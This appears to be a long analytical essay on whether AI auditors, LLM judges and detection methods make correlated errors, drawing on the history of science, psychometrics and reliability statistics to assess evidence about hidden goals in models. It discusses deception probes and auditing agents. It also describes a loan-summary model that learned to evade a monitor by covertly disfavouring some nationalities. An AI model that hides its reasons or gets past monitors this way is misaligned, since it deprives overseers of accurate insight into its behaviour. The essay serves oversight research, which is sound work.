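AI models often make the same mistakes, so models from different companies may not give independent opinions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the recorded answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Good models often agree because they are right, so for each pair of models they looked only at the questions that both got wrong. On average, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, pairs matched 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company tended to share more errors, but so did more accurate models, even after accounting for company and architecture.

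Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. They started from an existing score that subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For example, two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. If they are instead both right or both wrong on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined the score to count two different wrong answers as disagreement and to use the probability a model gives to each option. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained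 little of this trend, and the study did not establish its cause.

Several 2026 experiments tested models as judges. In one, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine worth about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected for independent judges of the same accuracy. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority answer of 100 people, who were themselves divided on some ambiguous sentences. But on a second task, where the correct answers were not in doubt, the panel was still worth only 2.0 independent judges.

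Newer models are more accurate, but their errors are no more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 cases. Each model was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

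Correlations like these can mislead. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 on 568 questions. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, because any two forecasters who put the chance of an event at 30% will both be far off if it happens. Jo, Garg and Raghavan make a more general criticism in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026). They reanalysed the two sets of multiple-choice answers that Kim and colleagues had used, but allowed for some questions being harder than others. Most of the unexplained correlation disappeared, and some turned slightly negative.

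However, Jo and colleagues don't conclude that the models are independent. They had to estimate each question's difficulty from the models' own answers, so they couldn't distinguish a misconception shared by all the models from a hard question. OpenAI's models seemed uncorrelated when analyzed alone, but the correlation emerged as models from other companies were added.

People who rely on an audit can mostly set this dispute aside. Knight and Leveson said of their programs that it matters to the user that they fail together, not why. If all three auditors miss a goal because it is well hidden, their all-clears are as weak as if they had all learned the same misconception. But the reason affects the remedy, because an auditor with a different AI model might not share the misconception but would still face the same well-hidden goal.

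### What this means for audits run by AI agents

AI agents already do some auditing work. *AuditBench* (2026), for example, compares the tools that such agents use to uncover hidden behaviours in 56 test models. If two firms rely on such agents, a regulator might assume that their errors are independent because the reports carry different company names and the firms use different AI suppliers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns against judging independence by such labels and recommends measuring how the models fail instead.

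Better models could also make agreement less informative. More capable agents should miss fewer goals, but if the trend Kim and Goel found carries over to auditing, they will increasingly miss the same ones. Using weaker models for variety can reduce accuracy, however. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small open ones, the panel was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone.

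An auditor that resembles the model it examines may also miss mistakes that it would make itself. Goel and colleagues had nine judges grade the written answers of 39 models. After controlling for accuracy, they found that every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts a wrong answer that it would have given too. A judge that shares a model's mistaken idea of honesty would probably pass that model's dishonest answers. Choosing a judge from another company may not prevent this.

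I'm not sure how far these results apply to audits, because answering a multiple-choice question is very different from spending days looking for a hidden goal. Agents in a long search may happen to follow different leads, which would make their misses less alike, or they may all start with the same few suspicions. I would not use a correlation of 0.56 in a calculation about audits, but I would not assume zero either.

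### What dependent auditors still catch

Dependent auditors can still catch some of each other's mistakes. In the blind-spot example, a single auditor misses 40 of the 100 hidden goals. Twenty of these are in the blind spot, but the other 20 are ordinary misses that another auditor might catch. A second auditor finds 15 of those 20 and a third finds about four more, which leaves only about one to find outside the blind spot.

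Experiments with redundant programs show a similar pattern. When Ron and colleagues let every possible trio of their programs vote, the average number of failures per million tests fell from 387 to 131. Much of that drop came from outvoting one program that had caused more than half of all the failures. The worst trios still failed on 419 tests, because at least two of their members made the same mistake. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test with twelve models and 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the proportion of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently. When the programs came from a single model, that share was below 30%.

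Results for panels of judges are mixed. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports that a panel of 21 judges, equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges, outperformed every one of its members. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that agreement among different models identified correct answers better than checking by a single model. In Kohli's experiment, though, the best judge did about as well as the panel or better, and in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84% of the time, while the best model was right 91% of the time. These last two results are a weaker objection to panels than they seem, because identifying the best judge requires knowing the right answers, and a regulator choosing an auditor usually doesn't know them.

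Auditors' findings also don't have to be combined by vote. For 98.4% of the questions about Colombian law, at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer. Fifteen random guessers would do equally well on questions with four options, but the result becomes useful when someone can check which answer is right. One success is enough to show that a model has a capability, so extra auditors are more useful for finding hidden capabilities than for endorsing an all-clear.

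Additional auditors help most when they don't share the existing auditors' blind spot. In the example, seven more auditors of the same kind would find about one more of the 100 hidden goals, while a single auditor who could detect goals in the blind spot might find as many as 20.

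## When different methods agree about something unseen

Choosing an auditor who uses a different method is one way to avoid the others' blind spot. Suppose one auditor holds long conversations with a model, and another uses a probe to read its internal activity. The model may recognise that the conversations are a test, and the probe's designers may have trained it on poor examples. Because these weaknesses have different causes, two auditors who find the same goal in the model are less likely to share a mistake than if both had held conversations.

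*From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) lists four methods that auditors can use to test a model for strategic deception: changing the incentive to deceive and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes, reading its written reasoning, checking its stated intentions against its later actions, and probing its internal representations.

### How Perrin counted molecules

Nineteenth-century scientists could not see atoms, and many doubted that atomic theory was worth keeping. Historians widely credit the French physicist Jean Perrin with ending the argument in the early twentieth century. According to Coko's *Jean Perrin and the philosophers' stories*, the best-known part of Perrin's case is his description of 13 procedures for finding Avogadro's number, N, the number of molecules in a gram-molecule (a standard quantity of a substance).

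One procedure uses electrolysis, in which an electric current splits molecules into charged ions. If each ion from hydrochloric acid carries a charge e, then splitting a gram-molecule of the acid takes a total charge F = N × e. Chemists already knew F, so anyone who could measure e could calculate N.

Another way to measure Avogadro's number, N, uses Brownian motion, the constant jiggling of tiny grains in a liquid. According to the kinetic theory, which explains heat as the motion of molecules, a molecule at temperature T has a mean kinetic energy of 3RT/2N, where R is a known constant. Perrin could not see molecules, but he assumed that a visible grain has the same mean energy. The grains should then thin out with height, as air does on a mountain, at a rate that depends on their weight and energy. Perrin counted the grains at different heights, worked out their energy and solved for N.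 He then tested Albert Einstein's theory of Brownian motion and got similar values. His 13 results ranged from about 6 to 7.5 × 10²³, and the modern figure is 6.02 × 10²³.

*The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers* (van Fraassen, 2008) recounts how the chemist Jean-Baptiste Dumas measured the vapour densities of mercury and sulphur in the 1820s and could not reconcile them with atomic theory. By 1836 Dumas said he would erase the word "atom" from science if he had his way. Chemists later traced the conflict to a wrong assumption about how many atoms each molecule of vapour contained.

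### What the agreement let physicists conclude

The American philosopher Wesley Salmon argued in 1984 that without molecules as their common cause, electrolysis and Brownian motion would be unrelated, and the match between their numbers would be an astonishing coincidence. Two auditors who pick the same goal from a list of 20 provide the same kind of evidence, but a number can be wrong in many more ways than a choice from a short list. If a mistaken method were equally likely to give any of ten orders of magnitude, twelve mistaken methods would all match a thirteenth only once in a trillion times.

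That figure assumes that the methods' errors were independent, but they were only partly independent. Perrin's own measurement and his test of Einstein's theory both assumed that a grain has the same mean energy as a molecule. If that had been false, both results could have been wrong by the same factor. The argument is still strong because other methods, such as electrolysis, did not depend on this assumption.

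Mayo (1986) describes a narrower conclusion drawn by the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, who thinks Perrin inferred the most probable cause of his results, not the truth of any particular theory about that cause. This fits what happened later, since physicists soon abandoned Perrin's picture of molecules as perfectly hard, elastic balls but kept his count. Agreement between a probe and a behavioural test might likewise show that something inside a model causes it to mislead people, even if the auditors are wrong about the model's goal.

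Van Fraassen rejects the usual story that Perrin proved atoms to be real. He thinks the problem with atomic theory was that it contained quantities, such as the mass of a molecule, that no experiment could determine. In his view, a good theory must let scientists determine every such quantity by measurement, which he calls determinability, and different measurements must give the same value, which he calls concordance. The measurements may rely on the theory itself, provided their results could have contradicted it. He thinks Perrin's achievement was to meet these requirements. At the end of his 1910 monograph, Perrin showed that one can equate two formulas for Avogadro's number, N, so that N drops out. This leaves a relation between, for example, the decay of radium and Brownian motion that involves only observable quantities.

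Salmon would say that agreement between very different methods could justify saying that a model has a certain goal. Van Fraassen would take the same agreement to justify using the word "goal" to predict one measurement from another. He also points out that claiming a theory fits every phenomenon goes as far beyond the evidence as claiming it is true. So even if a regulator cares only about what a model does, an auditor who replaces "this model has no hidden goal" with "this model will never act as if it had one" still needs evidence about situations that nobody has tested.

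### How psychologists test their tests

Psychologists also try to measure things they cannot see, such as intelligence or anxiety. They can sometimes check a test against an outcome, for example by comparing aptitude scores with later performance at work. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) deals with cases where no such outcome is enough to judge the test by. A test has construct validity if it measures the unobservable property, or construct, it was designed to measure. Cronbach and Meehl thought that successful predictions about very different kinds of behaviour are stronger evidence of construct validity than successful predictions about similar kinds.

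In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) turned the idea into a procedure. They pointed out that every score reflects both the trait a test measures and the method it uses. To separate the two, they proposed measuring several traits by several methods and comparing all the correlations.

In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of each other for honesty and courtesy had a correlation of 0.74. But the honesty ratings had a correlation of only 0.12 with honesty scores from a word-association test. The classmates had probably reported how much they liked each child.

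An auditor could apply the procedure to AI models. Suppose the auditor scores 60 models for deceptiveness and refusal (the tendency to decline requests), using both behavioural tests and probes, which gives each model four scores. The correlations in this table are invented. Those in brackets show how well each measure's results agree when the auditor repeats it.

| | Deceptiveness (tests) | Refusal (tests) | Deceptiveness (probe) | Refusal (probe) |
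|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptiveness (tests) | (0.90) | | | |
| Refusal (tests) | 0.30 | (0.92) | | |
| Deceptiveness (probe) | 0.65 | 0.15 | (0.88) | |
| Refusal (probe) | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.35 | (0.90) |

The correlations of 0.65 and 0.70 must be high because each compares two ways of measuring the same property. This requirement is called convergent validity. They must also be higher than 0.15 and 0.12, which compare different properties measured by different methods. Campbell and Fiske thought this requirement almost too obvious to state, but they found that published tests often failed it. The correlations of 0.65 and 0.70 should also be higher than 0.30 and 0.35, which compare different properties measured by the same method. Passing these last two comparisons is evidence of discriminant validity, meaning that the measures distinguish the properties. Campbell and Fiske also wanted the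 properties to be related in the same pattern whichever method was used, but checking this requires at least three properties.

Suppose 0.30 and 0.35 were both 0.80. The tests and probes would agree as closely as before, but the choice of method would affect the scores more than the property did. This could happen if an AI judge marked every evasive reply as both deceptive and a refusal, and if both probes mostly responded to unusual prompts. Someone who looked only at the 0.65 would think the deceptiveness measures had passed.

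The matrix can also look better than it should. Campbell and Fiske noted that overlap between two methods raises all the correlations between them, so one can still check whether the same-trait correlations are higher than the rest. But an error might affect only one trait. If the people who wrote the deception tests and those who trained the deception probe all mistook role-play for deception, only the 0.65 correlation would rise, making the matrix look excellent despite the shared error.

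High correlations show that the measures rank the models similarly, not that any particular model is honest. Similar rankings are possible only if the models differ, so if none of the 60 models had a hidden goal, the auditor could not use them to validate a measure of hidden goals.

### Does varied evidence always confirm more?

Many scientists assume that varied evidence supports a claim more strongly than repetition of the same evidence. Philosophers call this the variety-of-evidence thesis. Bovens and Hartmann found exceptions to it in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (2002).

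In a simplified version of their model, a method is reliable with probability p, in which case it is always right. Otherwise it answers at random and raises an alarm with probability a, whatever the truth. The likelihood ratios for two alarms are:

two independent methods: [(p + a(1 − p)) / (a(1 − p))]²

one method used twice: (p + a²(1 − p)) / (a²(1 − p))

Suppose a method has a 20% chance (p) of being reliable, and an unreliable method raises an alarm 10% of the time (a). Two alarms from independent methods have a likelihood ratio of 12.25 and raise the probability of a hidden goal from 10% to 58%. Two alarms from the same method have a ratio of 26 and raise it to 74%. The repeated alarm is stronger evidence because a method that answers at random would rarely raise two alarms in a row, so the repetition suggests that the method works. In general, alarms from independent methods are stronger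 evidence only if (1 − a)(1 − p) is less than 0.5.

Claveau (2013) objected in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* that unreliable methods in science are usually biased, not random. When the OPERA experiment seemed to find neutrinos travelling faster than light, repeating it with the same faulty equipment would have given the same wrong result. A second experiment, ICARUS, was more useful because it had its own detector, although it used the same neutrino beam. If an unreliable method always gives the same answer, a second alarm from it adds no evidence. In the example, the probability of a hidden goal would stay at 28% after a second alarm from the same method, while alarms from two independent methods would still raise it to 58%.

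The right model for an audit depends on the tool. An auditor who applies the same probe to the same transcripts will get the same readings, as in Claveau's model. An AI agent that starts a new investigation may follow different leads, so if it tends to invent problems, it may invent different ones each time. Its repeated findings therefore deserve some credit. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) objects that in both models an unreliable instrument gives no relevant information. Real probes and agents are probably imperfect but still informative.

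Claveau found exceptions too. In his model, making partly independent methods more independent can weaken the evidence, but only if each method is at least 82% likely to be unreliable. Claveau and Grenier later concluded that the thesis can fail no matter how reliable the sources are, and called it at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb". Whether these cases count against the thesis depends partly on how one measures degrees of independence.

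Bovens and Hartmann's exception does not help an auditor who finds nothing, because repeated all-clears give little reason to trust an unproven method. In the example, two all-clears from independent methods would lower the probability of a hidden goal from 10% to 6.4%, compared with 7.8% for one method used twice. Using different methods is better here, but neither pair of all-clears is strong evidence that there is no hidden goal.

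### Is a model's goal one thing?

Perrin's methods could agree because there was a definite number of molecules to count, but a model's goal may not be definite in the same way.

On one realist view of goals, associated with the philosopher Jerry Fodor, an agent wants something if it has an internal representation of that outcome that plays the right part in causing its actions. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that language agents, programs that use a language model to store plans and act on them, can have beliefs and desires in this sense. It reaches the same conclusion from theories that define desires by how an agent is disposed to act. But it acknowledges that some philosophers would disagree because these systems work so differently inside from people.

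If Fodor's view is right, a goal could be a common cause of the kind Salmon described. It would produce both the model's behaviour and the patterns a probe detects, so agreement between the two would be evidence that the goal exists. A language agent's written plan would not be enough, since the model might also represent an outcome it never writes down.

The other view is that goals are patterns in behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a system has a goal if we can reliably predict what it does by treating it as though it has that goal. We don't need to find the goal as a separate object inside the system. On this view, a model might have a fairly clear goal in some situations and none in others.

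Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, show how hard it can be to decide whether a model is deceiving on purpose. They discuss a model trained to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any open mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the other countries more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have planned to conceal its reasons, or it may just have acquired a habit of criticising some applicants. Smith and colleagues compare such cases to a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play. If the dog keeps whining even though its owner is clearly sceptical, it has probably learned a habit and isn't trying to mislead anyone.

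Investigators can run similar experiments on models. For example, they could tell the loan model that the monitor now allows it to mention nationality openly. If the model was hiding its reasons, it might start to state them, but if it left them out by habit, it would probably continue to do so. However, Smith and colleagues warn that facts about current models' beliefs and goals may be underdetermined, in which case even perfect methods would have nothing definite to agree on.

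Disagreement between methods is therefore ambiguous. A probe and a behavioural test might disagree because one is faulty, or because "deception" covers several unrelated things. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), which tests probes on ten sets of deceptive and honest answers, favours separate detectors for different kinds of deception. Dumas faced a similar ambiguity when his measurements conflicted. He blamed the idea of atoms, but the mistake was in his assumptions about molecules.

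Auditors can start without settling the philosophical dispute, because both sides can accept that a hidden goal is a stable tendency. But the dispute affects what a probe adds. For a realist, the probe may detect the goal itself, while on the pattern view it can only give a reason to expect the tendency to continue in untested situations.

### How AI evidence compares with Perrin's

Many AI tests fail the checks that psychologists recommend. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies construct validity to benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), that review of 445 benchmarks found that more than half used a contested definition of what they measured or gave none. Just under half offered no argument or evidence that they were valid.

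In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, set aside eight with technical problems and compared how the rest ranked the models. Benchmarks for the same ability, such as reasoning, usually gave similar rankings, but benchmarks for the same safety property often did not. For refusal and bias, many correlations were close to zero or negative.

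The scoring format also mattered more than the property. When Desai and colleagues distinguished three formats, sharing a format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as measuring the same property did. When they grouped benchmarks only by whether an AI judge scored them, measuring the same property did not predict greater agreement. The classmates' ratings had the same problem in 1934. Desai and colleagues caution that safety properties may have several parts that need not be correlated, so weak agreement does not prove that the benchmarks are bad.

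Results were better where designers had thought carefully about what a test should distinguish. Researchers created over-refusal benchmarks to catch models that decline harmless requests, because refusal benchmarks could not identify that fault. Models that ranked high on one kind of benchmark strongly tended to rank low on the other, and refusal and over-refusal needed separate explanations more than any other pair of concepts.

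Some studies have used Campbell and Fiske's criteria more directly. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) gave language models personalities to imitate and measured six traits in several ways. On the main dataset, 99% of the comparisons showed some convergence, but only 68% met all three criteria the study applied. Hidden goals will probably be harder to measure, since the experimenters had assigned these personalities openly. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that models' answers about themselves did not match their behaviour well. It used human ratings as its main standard because AI judges might share biases with the models they judge.

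*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that researchers can't just rely on many flawed measurements averaging out to a good one, and also need a formal model of how the scores relate to the ability. Perrin had equations connecting Avogadro's number to the charge on an ion and to the energy of a grain, so each experiment gave a value for the same quantity. Auditors have no equation that connects a probe reading of 0.8 to the proportion of conversations in which a model will lie. They can check whether the two rise together across many models, but not whether the two agree for a single model.

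The evidence about hidden goals is therefore closer to what Dumas had in 1836 than to what Perrin had in 1910. Auditors could strengthen it by making predictions that might fail. For example, one team could use a probe to predict how often a model will mislead people in a new setting, and publish the prediction before another team measures the actual rate with different tests and judges.

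## Estimating what the auditors missed

The odds rule requires each auditor's miss rate, which nobody can determine from an all-clear. Auditors could borrow the methods that medical statisticians, wildlife biologists and aircraft engineers have used to estimate errors nobody saw, but each method relies on an assumption that may fail for AI models.

### Error rates without an answer key

Doctors often have to judge a diagnostic test without knowing which patients are ill. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each observer's error rates in such cases. The method starts with a guess at the true answers, such as the majority opinion, and calculates how often each observer disagrees with it. It then revises the guess, giving more weight to observers who seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates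 settle.

This can work because error rates affect how often observers agree. Suppose the three auditors from the earlier example, who each miss 40% of hidden goals and raise false alarms on 10% of other models, examine 1,000 models, of which 100 have a hidden goal. The regulator knows none of these figures and sees only the reports. On average, they look like this:

| Who raises an alarm | Models |
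|---|---|
| Nobody | 662.5 |
| One auditor alone | 82.5 for each auditor |
| Two auditors but not the third | 22.5 for each pair |
| All three | 22.5 |

Any two auditors flag 45 models in common, about twice as many as expected by chance. If the auditors are conditionally independent, only the hidden goals can explain the extra overlap.

The reports can form eight patterns, but the total is fixed at 1,000, so only seven of the frequencies are independent. There are also seven unknowns: the share of models with a hidden goal, and a miss rate and a false-alarm rate for each auditor. If θ is that share, m a miss rate and f a false-alarm rate, each pattern gives an equation such as

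P(all three raise an alarm) = θ(1 − m₁)(1 − m₂)(1 − m₃) + (1 − θ)f₁f₂f₃

Solving the equations gives the correct figures of 10%, 40% and 10%. It also gives a second solution, in which 90% of models have a hidden goal and the auditors mostly flag the models that don't. To rule this out, the regulator must also assume that the auditors do better than chance.

Two auditors provide only three independent frequencies for five unknowns. In the example, they both flag 45 models, each flags another 105 alone, and they both clear 745. All of the following explanations fit those numbers exactly:

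| Models with a hidden goal | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0% | 12% |
| 10% | 40% | 10% |
| 50% | 70% | 0% |

The regulator could not tell whether the auditors find every hidden goal or miss most of them.

*A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* (Lewis and Torgerson, 2012) describes a solution that Hui and Walter published in 1980. Researchers apply both tests to two populations with different disease rates. The second population adds three frequencies but only one unknown, its own disease rate, so there are six frequencies for six unknowns. In general, R tests need at least R / (2ᴿ⁻¹ − 1) populations, according to *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland*.

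For AI audits, the two populations might be models from two developers. But the method assumes that each auditor's error rates are the same in both populations, which may not hold if an auditor knows one developer's training methods better. Lewis and Torgerson also warn that the method can perform very poorly when the two disease rates are similar, and nobody knows whether hidden goals are more common in one developer's models than in another's.

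Even when the equations have a solution, it may be very imprecise. Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, describes how Gastwirth and Sinclair applied the method to 411 American criminal trials from the 1950s in which both the judge and the jury gave a verdict. Treating burglary and car theft as the two populations, they estimated that juries acquitted 19% of guilty defendants, with a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Their estimate that judges would convict none of the innocent defendants had a standard error of 40 points.

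### Why unanimous all-clears are no help

Suppose three auditors examine 40 models for hidden goals and clear them all. They would file the same reports if no model had a hidden goal and the auditors never raised false alarms, if all 40 had one and the auditors could not detect it, or in any mixture of these two cases.

*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) proves a more general result about panels of AI models. If the panel might respond the same way whether or not a property is present, its reports are compatible with any share of cases having the property, from none to all. This holds even if we assume that the panel raises at least as many alarms for cases with the property as for those without it, because a panel that responds identically to both satisfies that assumption.

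Information from outside the reports can narrow the range. Suppose we know that an auditor flags at least a proportion a of the models that have a hidden goal. If the auditor flags a proportion w of all models, then, leaving sampling error aside,

share of models with a hidden goal ≤ w / a

If an auditor catches at least 60% of hidden goals and flags 3% of models, then at most 5% of models have a hidden goal (3% divided by 0.6). The same calculation works for a panel of auditors, even if their judgments are dependent, as long as both rates are known for the panel as a whole. But the 60% has to be measured on models where someone already knows the answer, such as test models in which researchers have planted goals.

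Disagreement between judges is more useful than agreement. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, points out that if two judges give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. A regulator can know this without knowing the answer. If the judges agree, they may both be right or both be wrong.

### When auditors are not independent

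If the auditors do raise some alarms, the equations will have a solution even when the independence assumption is false. The three auditors who share a blind spot for 20% of hidden goals each miss 40% overall. A regulator who solved the seven equations as though these auditors were independent would get a miss rate of 25% and conclude that 8.2% of models had a hidden goal, when the true share is 10%. The solution would imply that all three auditors had missed the same hidden goal in about one of the 1,000 models, rather than the actual 21.

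The reports would not reveal the mistake, because seven unknowns can fit these seven frequencies exactly. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, showed more generally that wrong assumptions about how tests depend on each other can bias the estimates, and that with only a few tests, the usual checks may not distinguish a wrong assumption from a right one. *Latent Class Analysis*, a review of research on diagnosing the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, found that two common forms of dependence are typically very difficult to tell apart with ten tests or fewer.

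The errors often make the tests look better than they are. Spencer explains that the method has no data on the true condition, so in effect it sorts cases into whichever two groups make the tests look most accurate. In one study, researchers gave three hearing tests to 666 people and also knew who had impaired hearing. The first test wrongly flagged 40% of people without an impairment and missed 34% of those with one. The method estimated these rates at 13% and 16%.

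Albert and Dodd later found that knowing the truth for even a small percentage of cases makes the estimates much less sensitive to the assumed form of dependence, according to NIH's *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard*. For hidden goals, researchers would probably have to build the known cases themselves.

Auditors also have too few models for a precise estimate. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity* simulated Hui and Walter's method for a tuberculosis test in cattle. The method needed about 50,000 samples to measure a detection rate of 70% to within about five percentage points. Only a few companies train frontier models. If auditors had examined 30 such models and 10% had a hidden goal, the estimated miss rate would depend on three models. New versions of a model might not count as separate cases, since a goal could carry over from one version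 to the next.

Transcripts are much more plentiful, so auditors could use these methods to estimate how often AI judges misgrade them. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that a model's repeated judgments of the same item were strongly correlated, and that ignoring this made estimates biased and overconfident, so auditors would have to account for the correlation. Even if they estimated the judges' errors perfectly, they would not detect a hidden goal that never affected a transcript.

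### Estimating unfound flaws from overlap

A red team that lists separate flaws provides more to count than an auditor who gives a single verdict. Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Software engineers adopted this method, called capture-recapture, in 1992 to estimate how many faults an inspection had missed, according to *Capture recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*.

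Suppose one red team finds 20 ways to get past a model's safeguards, and a second team finds 15, including 10 of the same ones. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so perhaps it finds about half of all flaws. If its 15 flaws are half of the total, there are 30:

total flaws = (20 × 15) / 10 = 30

The teams found 25 different flaws between them, so the estimate is that five remain.

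This estimate assumes that the second team was as likely to find the flaws on the first team's list as any others. That is false if some flaws are hard for everyone to find. Suppose there are really 60 flaws, of which 20 are easy to find and 40 are hard. The first team finds 80% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, while the second finds 60% and 7.5%. On average, they find 20 and 15 flaws, with 9.9 in common. Their reports look the same as before, but about 35 flaws remain instead of five. The second team seemed to find half of all flaws only because the first team's list was mostly easy ones.

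*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes the same effect in separately written programs, which tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. In Kohli's experiment, all nine AI judges were wrong about 51 of the 1,000 items. If nine red teams had a similar weakness, the flaws they all missed would not appear in any overlap between their findings.

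The estimate can also be too high. If one team concentrates on cyberattacks and the other on chemistry, they may find few of the same flaws because they looked in different places. If they had only three flaws in common, the formula would give a total of 100.

Before counting the overlap, the teams must also decide when two flaws are the same. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies methods for counting unseen species to machine learning, treats the choice of what to count as a key step. Two differently worded prompts that get past the same safeguard might be one flaw or two. If the teams decided that the second team's five other flaws were variations on flaws the first team had found, the overlap would rise to 15 and the estimated total would fall to 20, all of which the teams would already have found.

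More elaborate methods allow for some of these problems. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) compared several of them and recommended a model in which some defects are harder to find than others, together with an estimator called the jackknife. For two teams, the simplest jackknife takes the 25 flaws found and adds half of the 15 that only one team found. This gives 32.5, still far below the true total of 60 in the example.

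More teams would help. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for suitable estimates. But *Evaluation of capture recapture models* tested estimates on software requirements documents that students had written, and found them too low after one inspection and too high after a second. If red teams search the same areas, it is safest to treat the estimate as a minimum. The estimate also doesn't measure how serious the remaining flaws are, and one of the five could be the only flaw that would help someone build a weapon.

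### When the tests find nothing

A related method estimates how likely the next test is to reveal a new kind of failure. The Good–Turing estimator divides the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once by the number of tests. If 12 kinds each appeared once in 1,000 conversations, the chance that the next conversation will show a new kind is about 1.2%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops a different estimator of this chance that stays valid when testers use early results to decide whether to continue.

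If no failures appear at all, the Good–Turing estimate is zero, which is far too optimistic. An auditor can instead calculate how high the failure rate could be without making such a clean result surprising. If each trial independently has a probability p of failure, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 1,000 trials, this chance falls to 5% when

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, or p ≈ 0.3%

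If an audit runs 1,000 trials and finds no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%. For any large number n of clean trials, the bound is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A rate of 0.3% would still mean 3,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million clean trials.

The calculation also assumes that someone would notice every failure. If an AI judge recognises only 60% of them, the upper bound rises from 0.3% to 0.5%. If the judge never recognises a certain kind of failure, the tests put no upper bound on how often it happens, however many trials there are.

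### Testing for very rare failures

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. Littlewood and Strigini quote a requirement that systems on civil airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test software allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, one copy would run for more than a million years before its first failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

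If separately written versions of a program failed independently, running several together would avoid such long tests, but Butler and Finelli argued that no feasible experiment could establish independence at this level. Suppose two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours, about a thousand times as often as if they were independent. Engineers would probably see no joint failures in a hundred years of testing, and might wrongly conclude that the versions were independent. A regulator could make the same mistake about two auditors who had never missed the same goal in a few dozen test models.

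Littlewood and Strigini asked what someone who started out knowing nothing about a program's failure rate should believe after it had run for a time t₀ without failing. On their assumptions, the probability that it will run for a further time t without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

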